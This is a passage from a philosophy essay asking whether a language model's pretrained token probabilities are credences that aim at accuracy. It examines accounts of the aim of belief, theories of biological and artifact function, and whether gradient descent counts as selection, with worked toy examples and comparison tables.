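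Something can have a standard of correctness without having an aim in any stronger sense. Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, gives the example of assertion. A false assertion is incorrect, but liars make assertions in order to say something false. So even if accuracy makes a model's number correct, it doesn't follow that the number's purpose is to be accurate.

The argument from training would have to go in the other direction, from how training shapes a number to a standard for that number. Shah and Velleman's *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005) gives a reason for caution. Velleman had earlier claimed that if some mechanism keeps an attitude in line with the truth, the attitude is correct only if it is true. He gave this up after Shah objected that how a mechanism regulates an attitude need not settle how the attitude ought to turn out. They now think that to call something a belief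 is to describe it as regulated for truth and, separately, to hold it to the standard of truth.

Shah and Velleman's point is an objection to the claim that a model's probabilities are incorrect when inaccurate merely because training made them track something. It is a weaker objection to Hofweber and colleagues, who derive the standard for a model's states from what those states are supposed to do. A function does set a kind of standard, since a heart that fails to pump is defective. But that kind of standard applies to hearts as well as beliefs, and Shah and Velleman would presumably deny that people are applying it when they call a belief mistaken.

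Shah and Velleman also deny that there is always a fact about whether the standard of truth applies to an attitude. Their example is a philosopher who has long regarded a colleague as an adversary. This view has survived some chances to be refuted, but it might be only a useful fantasy that spurs the philosopher on. They think the philosopher has to decide whether to hold it to the standard of truth. If the same is true of language models, then once investigators have described how a model's number responds to evidence and what it does, there may be no further fact about whether it is a belief. Shah and Velleman allow that psychologists can study the factual part alone, which they call truth-regulated acceptance. Acceptance is the attitude of regarding something as true, which beliefs share with assumptions and imaginings. A model's number would need to involve some graded form of acceptance,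 and a history of scoring does not show that it does.

### Guesses aim at truth too

On the intention reading, belief aims at truth because believers aim at it. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen holds that believing a proposition, in the primary sense, is accepting it with the purpose of getting its truth value right. Many beliefs, such as those we form by looking around, involve no such purpose. He still counts them as beliefs because they are to some degree conducive to what someone with that purpose would be trying to do.

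Pretraining seems unable to satisfy the primary sense, since the network computes its probabilities whether or not it has any purposes. The secondary sense is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. A person who wants a true belief about Australia's capital could follow a good model's answer probabilities, but an atlas would serve them equally well. Steglich-Petersen avoids counting atlases as believers by limiting his claim to cognitive states, but whether a model's probabilities are cognitive states is the question in dispute.

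Owens objects that aiming at truth doesn't set belief apart, because guessing does it too. On his definition, doing something with a proposition, such as believing or guessing it, aims at truth if the person's purpose is to do so only if the proposition is true. In his example, a quizmaster offers $1 million for saying correctly whether the world's population is above 7 billion. A contestant who has no idea should guess, and guesses in order to be right. Someone of ordinary height who is offered $1 million to guess that they are seven feet tall can say the words but can't sincerely make the guess, because they wouldn't be trying to get it right.

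Yet the prize that makes the guess about population reasonable doesn't make a belief reasonable. The contestant weighs the purpose of being right against the money and time available, as people weigh all their purposes. Nobody can weigh truth against a reward in this way when making up their mind what to believe. People also don't decide when to believe something, as contestants can decide when to guess. Owens concludes that believing is not a purposive activity, and that talk of its aim probably just restates its standard of correctness.

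Defenders of a literal aim have replied in at least four ways:

- Steglich-Petersen argues that people do weigh the aim of belief against others when they decide whether to form a belief about something at all. Someone might prefer not to find out whether their partner is unfaithful. Critics answer that a person who declines to consider the question has not yet adopted the aim, so there is nothing to weigh.
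- Conor McHugh denies that only evidence can move people when they deliberate. Strong evidence that a friend has committed a crime may permit belief without compelling it, and loyalty may then tip the balance towards suspending judgement. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Aims and Exclusivity*, describes this as replacing the exclusive role of truth with a weaker demand.
- Atkinson (2019), in *Weighing Aims in Doxastic Deliberation*, finds McHugh's reply costly, because someone who ignores sufficient evidence out of loyalty does not seem to be aiming at truth. Atkinson proposes instead that people weigh several epistemic aims against one another, which requires no role for money or loyalty.
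- Shah and Velleman attribute the difference in control to the fact that guessing is an act and belief is a state.

These replies may save the idea that belief has an aim, but they do not show that everything with that aim is a belief. Sullivan-Bissett thinks Owens's example of guessing refutes this second claim. The same problem arises for credences. A player on a forecasting site that uses a proper scoring rule can submit the median of everyone else's forecasts, say 0.7, because medians tend to score well. The player enters that number for the sake of accuracy but may have formed no opinion about the event. A model's output that has been scored by log loss could likewise have the aim of a credence without being one.

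Pretraining looks more like belief than like guessing in one respect, because it offers no other rewards to weigh against accuracy. But this is only because developers chose to minimize log loss alone. They could add a reward for flattering the reader and give it whatever weight they liked. No comparable adjustment seems possible when a person deliberates about what to believe, and Owens thinks an aim cannot explain this feature of belief.

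### Accuracy as the job of a system

On the function reading, credences can aim at accuracy without anyone intending them to. McHugh says that cognitive systems with the relevant aim or function often regulate beliefs automatically. Velleman's earlier view combined the two readings. He held that sometimes a person tries to get a matter right, and at other times a system designed to ensure truth regulates the belief. Alexander Bird also defends a functional aim, though he and McHugh take the aim to be knowledge. Some authors place Ruth Millikan's account of belief in the same group. Knowledge would be an awkward aim for credences, since a credence of 0.7 in rain is not a failed attempt to know that it will rain.

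Whether training can give a network functions is a separate problem, but if it can, the function reading is the one the network could satisfy. The trained network, not the training process, is the best candidate for the system whose function is to keep the probabilities accurate. The function reading concerns whatever changes credences in response to evidence, as when a person's credence in rain goes up because they see dark clouds. Pretraining is more like the history that produced such a system. After it ends, the model's probabilities still vary with the text it is given. If a prompt mentions that Australia's parliament meets in Canberra, the probability of the answer "Canberra" should rise, and the network presumably responds this way because such responses lowered the loss in training.

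Owens doubts that the aims of a system inside a person could explain why the person ought to follow evidence. If a subsystem of mine aims at truth and fails, it is unclear why that makes me irrational unless I share its aim. Similarly, a network could contain a part whose function is to make certain numbers accurate, but that alone would not show that the numbers are the model's own credences rather than just the outputs of one of its parts.

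Shah has a different objection, which he calls the teleologist's dilemma. When people ask themselves whether to believe a president's claim about a foreign country's weapons, they immediately turn to whether the claim is true. Shah calls this transparency. But beliefs can also result from wishful thinking. If a state must respond to evidence alone to count as a belief, then wishful beliefs are not beliefs. If a looser connection to evidence is enough, that connection doesn't explain why only truth matters when people deliberate about what to believe. *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief* (Steglich-Petersen 2013) treats finding an aim weak enough to allow wishful beliefs and strong enough to explain transparency as a basic challenge for teleological accounts.

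Shah and Velleman accept the looser connection and explain transparency by the standard of correctness. People who ask whether to believe something are using the concept of belief, so they hold the answer to the standard of truth. Wishful thinking doesn't involve the concept, so it isn't held to the standard. Sullivan-Bissett objects that the standard can't require people to believe every truth, because there are infinitely many. At most, it permits them to believe a proposition if it is true. But someone who is merely permitted to believe a truth could judge that their partner is unfaithful and still decline to believe it, which transparency is supposed to make impossible.

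Nothing in pretraining corresponds to deliberating about what to believe, so a defender of the argument from training can also accept the looser connection. That helps the defender, because a model's probabilities can change a lot with the wording of a question. But with that connection, regulation for accuracy is only part of an account of belief. Shah and Velleman add a standard of correctness, which they think regulation cannot supply.

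### Whether the aim makes a state a credence

The constitution reading can be combined with the norm, intention or function reading. Philosophers who say that aiming at truth is constitutive of belief mean that nothing could be a belief without that aim, much as nothing could be water without being H₂O. Many also say that the aim distinguishes belief from every other attitude. The argument from training could show that a model's numbers are credences only if the aim were sufficient as well as necessary, and guesses and forecasting software are counterexamples to its sufficiency.

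Sullivan-Bissett rejects even the claim that the aim is necessary, holding that a state is a belief because of how it motivates action. She adopts Lucy O'Brien's formula that a belief, by itself and given a fixed set of desires, disposes someone to act in ways that would satisfy those desires if the belief were true. Velleman had objected that imagination can do the same, as when a child pretending to be an elephant behaves in ways that would suit an elephant. Sullivan-Bissett replies that even if belief and imagination motivate the same behavior in the game, they motivate differently in other contexts. On a similar account of credences, a state would be a credence because it produces something like the ticket buyer's pattern of choices, in which the price a person will pay rises with the credence.

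She does think that human belief is connected with truth, but only through a biological function of the mechanisms that produce our beliefs. That function is a contingent result of our history, so creatures with a different history could have beliefs without it. If she is right about belief, and the same is true of credence, the first premise holds at most for the credences of creatures like us. Training might then give a model's probabilities the function that human credences happen to have without making those probabilities credences. And states that guide what a model does could be credences even if nothing had selected them for accuracy.

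## Whether training gives a network functions at all

If credences aim at accuracy because some system has the function of keeping them accurate, then a language model's probabilities can share that aim only if a trained network can have a function. The second premise of the argument from training, which ties functions to selection, is supposed to guarantee that it can. But philosophers disagree about which processes count as selection, and some deny that functions depend on history.

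### Four accounts of function

A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only helping with breathing is its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander's selected-effects account explains this difference by the nose's history. We have noses partly because they helped our ancestors breathe, and not because they can hold up glasses. By Neander's 1991 definition for physiology, an item's function is to do whatever earlier items of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the underlying genotype.

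Garson (2016) lists three advantages of this account in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*. It separates functions from lucky accidents. It explains how biologists can account for a trait by citing its effects, as when they say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. It also allows for malfunction, because a broken arm has the same evolutionary history as a sound one.

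A network has no ancestors or genes, so under Neander's definition it has no functions. But most defenders of the account extend it beyond natural selection. Millikan includes learning by trial and error, in which an animal repeats whatever brought a reward, and she regards the later actions as copies of the earlier ones. She also holds that something new can derive a function from the mechanism that produced it, which gives her an answer to Krohs's objection that her theory cannot assign functions to new traits. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses this objection.

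Garson thinks a trait can have a function without being copied. If experimenters cover one of a newborn kitten's eyes for some months, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. This doesn't happen if they cover both eyes, so disuse alone can't explain it. Connections from the open eye displace those from the covered one. These connections, called synapses, don't reproduce, but some outlast others because they carry visual information, and Garson concludes that carrying it is their function. On this generalized account, a trait's function is the activity that led to it being reproduced or retained over alternatives in a population.

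On Nicholas Shea's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an outcome is one of a system's task functions if the system produces it robustly and something has stabilized the system's tendency to do so. To be robust, the system must produce the same outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes is not robust in this sense, but one that also responds to light just about is. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the system's own survival can stabilize the tendency.

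On Robert Cummins's causal-role account, when we explain a complex activity of a whole system, the function of a part is whatever it contributes to that activity, regardless of the part's history. If we are explaining circulation, the heart's function is pumping. The account has trouble explaining malfunction, because a part that cannot do something does not contribute it, and so does not have it as a function. Some defenders reply that biology doesn't need malfunction, and others define malfunction as statistically unusual behaviour.

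### Producers and consumers

Millikan's theory of representation also distinguishes the system that produces a representation from the consumers that use it to guide what they do. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small, dark and moving comes into view. The consumer is the set of mechanisms that shoot out the tongue. In beavers, the producer and the consumers are whole animals. One slaps its tail on the water, and others nearby dive for cover.

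Each tail slap is a new event, and may happen where and when no beaver has slapped before. It can still have the function of warning of danger there and then, because selection shaped the mechanism that produced it and the response of the beavers that hear it. Similarly, a network's probabilities are new for every text, so they can have a selected function only if they derive it from the network's weights, the adjustable parameters that training retains.

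A network can contain producers and consumers too. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules. Classifiers given only the model's activations identified whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the experimenters edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. So earlier layers of the network produced something like a record of the board, and later layers used it.

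During pretraining, however, no part of the network uses the token probabilities it outputs. The training program compares them with the text's actual next token, then supplies that token whatever the network predicted. Another program picks a token according to the probabilities and adds it to the text only when someone uses the model to write.

### One step of gradient descent

The repeated small adjustments in pretraining follow a method called gradient descent, which a toy model can illustrate. The model has to complete the text "Paris is the capital of" with either "France" or "Italy", and it has two weights, both starting at 0. It computes a score *z* for "France" by adding the first weight if the text contains "Paris" and the second if it contains "the". It then converts *z* into a probability for "France", *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

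1. Predict. The score is 0, so the model gives "France" a probability of 0.5.
2. Compute the loss. The text continues with "France", so the log loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693.
3. Compute the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. For a weight whose word is present, the slope is *q* − 1 = −0.5. It is negative, so raising the weight would lower the loss.
4. Change every weight slightly. The program multiplies each slope by a small step size, here 0.2, and subtracts the result from the weight. Both weights rise to 0.1.

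On the same text, the model would now give "France" a probability of 0.55, for a loss of 0.598. Training gave both weights equal credit, although the word "the" doesn't help predict the country.

The next text is "Rome is the capital of Italy". It doesn't contain "Paris", so the "Paris" weight isn't used and the score is 0.1, which gives "France" a probability of 0.525. The slope for the "the" weight is +0.525, so the program lowers that weight by 0.105, to −0.005. This erases the weight's gain from the first text and leaves the "Paris" weight unchanged.

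A large model has far more weights, and the program averages the slopes over many texts before each change, but the steps are the same.

### The case for calling it selection

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of artificial selection. Weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to survive training, just as traits that increase fitness are more likely to survive in evolution. A configuration's function is then determined by its role in lowering the loss. They see one crucial difference, since mutations are random whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss. But they don't think this undermines the argument, because in both cases an optimization process creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

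The difference between evolution and gradient descent matters more than they allow. In evolution, a new trait first appears and then spreads because of what it does, whereas in gradient descent the program calculates the benefit of a change before making it. When the "Paris" weight first reaches 0.1, that setting has no past effects that could explain why it is there.

Later training steps can explain why a change to a weight lasts. For example, one step might increase the weight a network gives to the word "Paris" when it predicts the next word. If "Paris" were as poor a guide to the next word as "the", later texts would reverse the increase. If the weight is still high after thousands of texts, that is because of the predictions it has led to. The best case for selection therefore rests on which changes last through many steps, not on the direction of any one step.

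Goldstein and Levinstein's appeal to optimization is also too broad. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl moves in the direction that lowers its height, but being low isn't its function. Persisting because of its effects isn't enough to give a thing a function either. Christopher Boorse's counterexample is a leak in a gas hose, which persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it.

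Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares natural selection and learning in more detail. Processes that create functions have five elements: an entity with features that can change, an environment, inputs from the environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features persist. In natural selection, the entity is a population, and its features are traits that become more or less common. In learning, the entity is a single system, and its features are dispositions or combinations of weights. So, for Butlin, a network can acquire functions without competing against other networks, because the same network at successive stages of training takes the place of successive generations.

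Butlin deals with cases like the gas leak by following Shea in listing the processes that create functions, instead of looking for one definition that covers them all. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that produce outcomes robustly. A leak is not such a system, whereas a language model gives high probabilities to the right tokens in an enormous variety of texts. Butlin adds that learning methods themselves have functions, since evolution or engineers produced them, which should make us more confident that their products have functions too.

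Other philosophers who apply Shea's account to language models reach similar conclusions. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière are unsure whether training involves selection but think learning alone may be enough to give a model functions. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Williams holds that pretraining stabilizes a disposition to produce statistically probable continuations of a text. That would be a function, though perhaps one that concerns only text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise treats whether a model's functions concern the world as a further question.

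Survival is another possible source of functions on Shea's account. For example, a company may keep a model in service because it predicts well. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) suggest that an AI system's functions might depend on whatever counts as survival for it. They also list its designers' aims and the purposes of the people and the system taken together as possible sources, and they do not choose among the three.

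### No copying and no population

Training alters a single network in place, so nothing reproduces. Millikan could reply that the weights derive a function from the training method. Engineers keep using gradient descent because it produces networks with low loss, and she allows that things that spread through a culture for such reasons can acquire functions. The method would then have the function of producing such networks. But engineers reuse it on purpose, so this function is hard to separate from their intentions.

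Garson's theory does not require copying, but it does require a population. Without that requirement, it would give functions to rocks on a beach, where hard rocks outlast soft ones. Those rocks are not a population in Garson's sense, because how long one lasts does not affect the others. Rocks in a pile do affect one another by grinding together, so Garson adds that each member of a population must interact with many others, not just its neighbours. Stones in a rock tumbler seem to meet even that condition, which suggests that interaction alone does not explain why synapses have functions and stones don't.

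It is not obvious what the population would be in training. Successive versions of a network never exist together, and most of the alternative settings that a gradient compares never exist at all. The most promising candidates are the weights, or groups of them, because they share a single prediction error. If the "Paris" weight had already been 2 when the toy model was trained on its first text, the model would have given "France" a probability of 0.88, and the "the" weight would have risen by only 0.024 instead of 0.1. When one weight already predicts well, the others change less, somewhat as one synapse can displace another.

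The analogy is imperfect because a synapse that loses the competition disappears, while an unhelpful weight stays close to zero. However, many developers shrink all the weights a little at each training step, so a weight remains large only if training on the texts keeps increasing it.

Under Hebb's rule, the connection between two neurons gets stronger when one frequently activates the other. Garson, however, denies that this rule alone creates new functions, because the connections do not compete. Gradient descent also strengthens and weakens connections, but how much it changes each one depends on how well all of them together predicted the text, so it falls between Hebb's rule and the process in the kitten's visual cortex. Garson offers the theory as an account of biological functions, so it may not apply to artefacts, but the competition over a shared error gives some reason to extend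 it to networks.

### Shared credit and by-products

Another objection is that gradient descent adjusts almost every weight at once, and in a model with hundreds of billions of weights, nobody can say what most of them are for. But many genes each make a small difference to the heart, and the heart has a function even if few of those genes have an obvious function of their own. Goldstein and Levinstein assign functions to configurations of weights, so they don't need to find one for every weight. We would still have to discover which weights work together, as the Othello experiment began to do.

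The toy example shows that credit does not have to stay spread out. Training on one text gave equal credit to a useful weight and a useless one, and training on a second text separated them. If "the" had appeared only in texts about France, no amount of training would have separated them. But then "the" would have helped to predict "France", and its weight would have helped to lower the loss.

Training also leaves behind things it never selected. If a weight matters only for a symbol that never occurs in the training text, the slope for that weight is always zero, so it keeps roughly its random starting value or shrinks along with the rest. Useful weights also have side effects, such as heating the computer's chips or producing odd predictions for texts unlike any in the training data.

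Training could still create functions despite by-products like these. Hearts make a thumping noise, and no one takes that as evidence that they have no function. The selected-effects account separates what a thing was selected for from whatever else it does, so the untouched weight and the heat can count as accidents.

By-products make it harder to judge a particular model, because training may not have selected a quantity found inside the network. If disabling the quantity makes the predictions worse, it currently contributes to them, which is enough for a causal-role function. To show that it has a selected function, researchers also need evidence that training preserved it because of this contribution. Developers often save copies of a network at intervals during training, and researchers could test these copies to check whether the quantity became established as it began to lower the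 loss.

### Functions without goals

Butlin argues that pretraining gives a network functions but no goals. For example, developers trained AlexNet to sort images into 1,000 categories. It learned to respond to pictures of pandas with a high probability for "panda", and Butlin thinks that classifying images is its function. But some things that have functions, such as hearts, don't pursue anything.

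On Butlin's view, a system has goals only if it has learned to produce outputs because of what they lead to later. For example, a video game player may have to make a move that scores nothing to reach a position where high scores are possible. A system can learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards, because each action affects the next situation and the learning method credits earlier actions for the later rewards they made possible. AlexNet could not learn this, because its answer for one image had no effect on which image came next.

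As in AlexNet's training, the network's predictions during pretraining don't change what it sees next, so it can't learn to make predictions for their effect on later text. When people use the finished model to write, each output becomes part of the next input, but Butlin points out that the model didn't learn to exploit this in pretraining.

If Butlin is right, a model that has only been pretrained cannot aim at accuracy in the sense of having it as a goal, and optimization alone cannot give a network a goal of its own, though Goldstein and Levinstein's wording might suggest that it can. But the function reading of the first premise doesn't require a goal, only a system whose job is to keep certain numbers accurate.

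### A network that arose by chance

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that an accidental collision of particles produced Swampman, an exact physical replica of Davidson. Davidson's friends would notice nothing unusual. But Swampman has no evolutionary or personal history, so on the selected-effects account its heart has no function. Standard versions of teleosemantics explain what a state represents by such functions, so they imply that Swampman's brain states represent nothing. Many people find this hard to believe.

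The same could happen to a network. Suppose random faults in a computer's memory produce a file in which every number matches the weights of a trained language model. The chance network computes the same probabilities as the trained one for any text, and they are equally well calibrated. An ordinary download differs from the chance file because it is copied from the trained file. So a disk could hold two identical files, only one of which encodes a network with functions.

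Neander replies to the original case that nothing so intricately organized arises in nature without selection or design. She argues that we are so used to inferring functions from organization that we do it even in an imaginary case where the inference fails. Millikan and Neander also compare their theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. People once found it natural to think there could be water without H₂O, but they were wrong. David Papineau accepts that Swampman might have thoughts but says that the theory describes only what thoughts are in the actual world. Peter Schulte objects that if there could be thoughts without the right history, the theory has not reduced thought to functions.

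The intuition that a chance duplicate has representations may be weaker for networks. In Swampman's case it rests partly on consciousness, which many philosophers think depends only on a person's present physical state. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to Swampman that something is red, and that looks like a representation. Someone who doubts that the trained network is conscious doesn't have this reason to attribute representations to its chance duplicate.

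Shea's account also faces the problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends it for machine learning because it doesn't depend solely on biological evolution. But the account still requires some history of selection, learning or survival, unless a designer supplies the function. So it implies that the trained network has functions and that the chance network, at first, has none. The chance network might acquire some later if its good predictions led people to keep it.

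Butlin accepts that whether a system is an agent depends on its history, and gives a less far-fetched example in which one system learns to play a game from rewards and another learns only to imitate the first. The two may behave identically, but Butlin counts only the first as an agent, because only its training was sensitive to the consequences of its moves.

Some accounts avoid the Swampman problem by making functions depend much less on history, or not at all. According to Bence Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. For Gualtiero Piccinini, a function is a regular contribution to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. These accounts may suit Swampman, but a network is not an organism and has no offspring, so they do not obviously give functions to either network. The causal-role account gives both networks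 the same functions.

This is a problem for anyone who argues, without relying on history, that training gives a model's probabilities the function of credences. If the chance network's probabilities have the same function as the trained network's, then that function doesn't come from training on log loss, which is only a reliable way of making a network with the right structure. The argument therefore needs a historical account of function. On such an account, no test of a model's present behaviour can establish what its probabilities are for, because that also depends on how the model came to be that way.

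The table applies each account to the trained network and to its chance double.

| Account | Does a trained network have functions? | Where do they belong? | Does the chance network have them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects, under Neander's definition for physiology | No, because it has no ancestors or genes | Nowhere in the network | No |
| Selected effects, with Millikan's derived functions | Yes, if the training method has a function of its own | The weights, and through them the intermediate states and the output | No |
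| Generalized selected effects (Garson) | Perhaps, if competition over a shared error is enough | Groups of weights directly, and intermediate states and the output by derivation | No |
| Task functions (Shea) | Yes, through learning from feedback | The output first, and the weights and intermediate states so far as they help to produce it | Not at first |
| Causal role (Cummins) | Yes, relative to the activity we want to explain | Any weights, intermediate states or output that contribute to that activity | Yes, the same ones |

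## Designers' intentions and the network's own functions

A clock has the function of showing the right time because its makers and owners want to know the time. Accuracy is their aim, not the clock's. A language model is also an artifact, and the function of its probabilities may be whatever people intend them to do, which is called their designer function. In that case the probabilities would be more like a clock reading than a person's credence. The argument from training relies instead on selected functions, which come from the training itself. Whether a network has such functions in its own right depends partly on how artifacts get their functions.

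### How artifacts get their functions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, theories of artifact function differ mainly in how much they make function depend on people's intentions. Neander ties the functions of bodily organs to natural selection, but she ties the functions of tools to the intentions of the people who design or use them. On her account, if someone designs a hammer, or picks up a shoe to drive in a nail, and believes or hopes that it will strike hard enough, then striking is its function from that moment, even if no earlier hammer or shoe did the job.

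Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, set a higher standard. They hold that functions depend on use plans, which are series of actions for reaching a goal with the help of objects. The plan for a coffee maker, for instance, includes filling it with water and ground coffee. People are justified in ascribing a function to an object, relative to a plan, if they meet three conditions:

- They believe that the object has a certain capacity and that the plan works partly because of it.
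- They can justify these beliefs.
- They have communicated the plan and their beliefs to other people, or they have received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds these beliefs.

Using an object is proper when it follows a socially established plan, usually one that recognized designers have communicated. So occasionally opening paint cans with a screwdriver doesn't make it a can opener. An object can also belong to several plans. An aspirin tablet is a painkiller in one and a blood thinner in another.

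Preston relies least on intentions. The proper function of plates is to hold food, because people have kept reproducing plates that held it. A plate under a flowerpot has only what Preston calls a system function, the causal role it currently plays, as in Cummins's account. Preston argues that a culture reproduces people's intentions to make plates along with the plates. In *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective*, Preston also warns against simply applying theories of biological function to artifacts, because fitness has no cultural counterpart.

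Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, describes two ways an item can have a function. It has a direct proper function if it is a copy of earlier items and exists because they performed that function. It has a derived proper function if it was produced by something whose own function is to do a job by producing such items. When a chameleon turns a shade of brown that no chameleon has turned before, the colour still has the function of camouflage, because the colour-changing mechanism has the function of camouflaging the animal. Artifacts get their derived functions from the intentions that produce them. Millikan holds that evolution has given intentions the function of bringing about what people intend. So if someone sets out to build a new kind of can opener, its function is to open cans even if it doesn't work.

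The theories disagree most about things that have never worked. A failed prototype has no history of success, so on Preston's view it has no proper function. Fertility charms are harder for Preston, since people have reproduced them for centuries for an effect they never had. It seems natural to say that they are for ensuring fertility, and only theories that refer to intentions can easily account for this. A confidence score would be a similar case if customers kept demanding it even though it had never been related to whether answers were correct.

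### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that a product's function can change, but not merely because people use it differently. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. After children began to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds for play and sold it as a toy, so its function changed. WD-40 was a formula for displacing water from machine parts. Many people now use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it lubricate better. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still "just a water displacer".

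They use this contrast to argue against the view that language models are just next-token predictors. Anyone who holds that view has to explain why we shouldn't go further and call them just number crunchers. The obvious answer is that training adjusted the number crunching until it predicted tokens. But developers usually train models further, to answer questions or give advice, and by the same standard that training makes the models more than token predictors.

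This argument does not apply to a network that has only been pretrained, because nobody has optimized it for anything except predicting text. Further training does not necessarily aim at accuracy either. Grzankowski and colleagues' own examples include training a model to satisfy users and to have an agreeable tone.

Other theories could also imply a different conclusion about WD-40. Houkes and Vermaas's theory requires only a justified and well-established plan for using it as a lubricant, like the plan for using aspirin to thin blood. On Preston's account, WD-40 could acquire the function of lubricating if the company kept making the same formula because people bought it as a lubricant. Similarly, a developer might keep a model in service, without retraining it, because customers found its probabilities a good guide to which answers were correct.

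Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that token prediction doesn't explain differences in what models can do. Suppose that one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, but the first can name pitchers from the 1970s and can't say how to whisk an egg. They compare the "just next-token" view to the gene's-eye view of evolution, on which selection acts only on genes. Critics of the gene's-eye view distinguish the genes that organisms copy from the organisms, whose success or failure in the world determines which genes spread. Similarly, Grzankowski and colleagues argue, a model assembles sentences by predicting tokens, but it has also learned associations among tokens that make the sentences sensible.

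That is a good reason to study what a model has learned, but it doesn't show that the associations have any function beyond prediction. A clock's gears are also worth describing in their own right, even though their function is to help tell the time.

### Truth by design

Designers' intentions might also explain how a model's words can be about the world. Steffen Koch argues that a model inherits the reference of names from its training text, much as someone who has heard Einstein's name can refer to him while knowing almost nothing about him. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses the text only as data about which words follow which. A researcher could likewise count how often "and" appears in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. The essay supports its objection partly by quoting ChatGPT's account of how it works. That is weak evidence, but the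 account fits what developers do in pretraining.

According to the essay, a model's sentences are true or false because its designers built it to answer queries with true sentences. A bank's automatic email to "Samuel" refers to a particular customer even if no employee was thinking of him. If a thermostat displays 70.3°F and that is the temperature, the display is true because the thermostat's makers designed it to show the true temperature.

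By the same reasoning, if programmers design a display to show the chance that an answer is correct, the figure on it can be accurate or inaccurate about the world. But this implies little about credences. The essay grants that a thermostat has no intentions, and its display can be right about the temperature without being anyone's belief. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about Grindrod's attempt to use Millikan's theory of language to give models' words meaning. Even if the attempt succeeds, it leaves open whether a model means anything intentionally, so it can't justify attributing mental properties to the model.

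Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* also considers the makers' role but comes to a different conclusion. If someone uses a map of Lisbon to find their way around Brussels, the map still represents Lisbon, and they are misusing it. Ruyant explains this by norms of use, which makers or established practice can set. Ruyant argues that language models represent a class of appropriate texts, which their makers help to define when they filter the data and choose what behaviour to encourage, and that taking the output as a direct description of the world is therefore a misuse. One of Ruyant's reasons is that many tokens are word fragments that stand for nothing in the world. This reason seems weak, since single letters stand for nothing either, and people use them to write about the world.

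### Parts that no designer knew about

Engineers don't write a network's weights by hand, and they usually don't know what each part of the network does. Hurshman has therefore argued that the parts of an opaque network can't get functions from engineers' intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals contributed to that purpose by forming the plates.

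The paper calls the corresponding functions in AI systems deployment functions. If people design, deploy or use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its deployment function, even if developers trained it only to predict tokens. The function of a part of the network is whatever it does that helps the chatbot answer. Unlike Cummins's causal roles, these functions are meant to allow for malfunction, because people's purposes set a standard that the system and its parts can fail to meet.

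The paper prefers deployment functions to selected ones because researchers who look inside models mostly want to predict failures or make the models more useful. Cappelen and Dever similarly suggest that we should attribute to an AI system whichever kind of purpose gives its interpreters the most knowledge, though they find it far from obvious which kind that is. But researchers also want to know why failures happen. If a chatbot repeats a popular myth, it has gone wrong by the standard of its deployment function, but the explanation may lie in what training selected.

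Appealing to intentions also creates a circularity problem. Teleosemantic theories are often meant to explain how anything can represent anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on these theories points out, the functions in such an explanation can't depend on intentions, which are already about things. Defenders of deployment functions can reply that they are explaining only representation in machines and can take human minds for granted. But a map's representation of a city also depends on human minds, and maps have no credences, so this kind of representation isn't enough for having credences.

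### Three cases of divergence

We can compare the theories by applying them to cases where people want accuracy about the world but training may have selected for something else.

1. *The assistant.* Engineers want a truthful assistant but train it only by log loss on text. For one question, 60% of the answers in the text repeat a myth. The network gives the myth a probability of 0.6, for an average loss of 0.673. If it had given the myth only 0.05, as the engineers would have liked, its average loss would have been 1.818.
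2. *The reader.* A user sees that a model gave the token "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and takes this to be a 90% chance that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Training scored the number only as a forecast of the next token.
3. *The proxy.* Engineers train another network, also by log loss, to estimate the probability that an answer is true, using answers that experts have marked. In these data, 90% of the answers that cite a source are true, and only 10% of the others. The network learns to detect citations. Later it has to judge answers that all cite sources, half of them false. It gives every one a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 1.204, when a constant 0.5 would have cost 0.693.

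The table shows whose aim accuracy about the world is in each case.

| Source of functions | The assistant | The reader | The proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions (Neander) | The engineers' | The user's | The engineers' |
| Use plans (Houkes and Vermaas) | The engineers', if they can justify expecting true answers | The user's, if the reading is justified and part of a shared plan | The engineers', if their early tests justified relying on the network |
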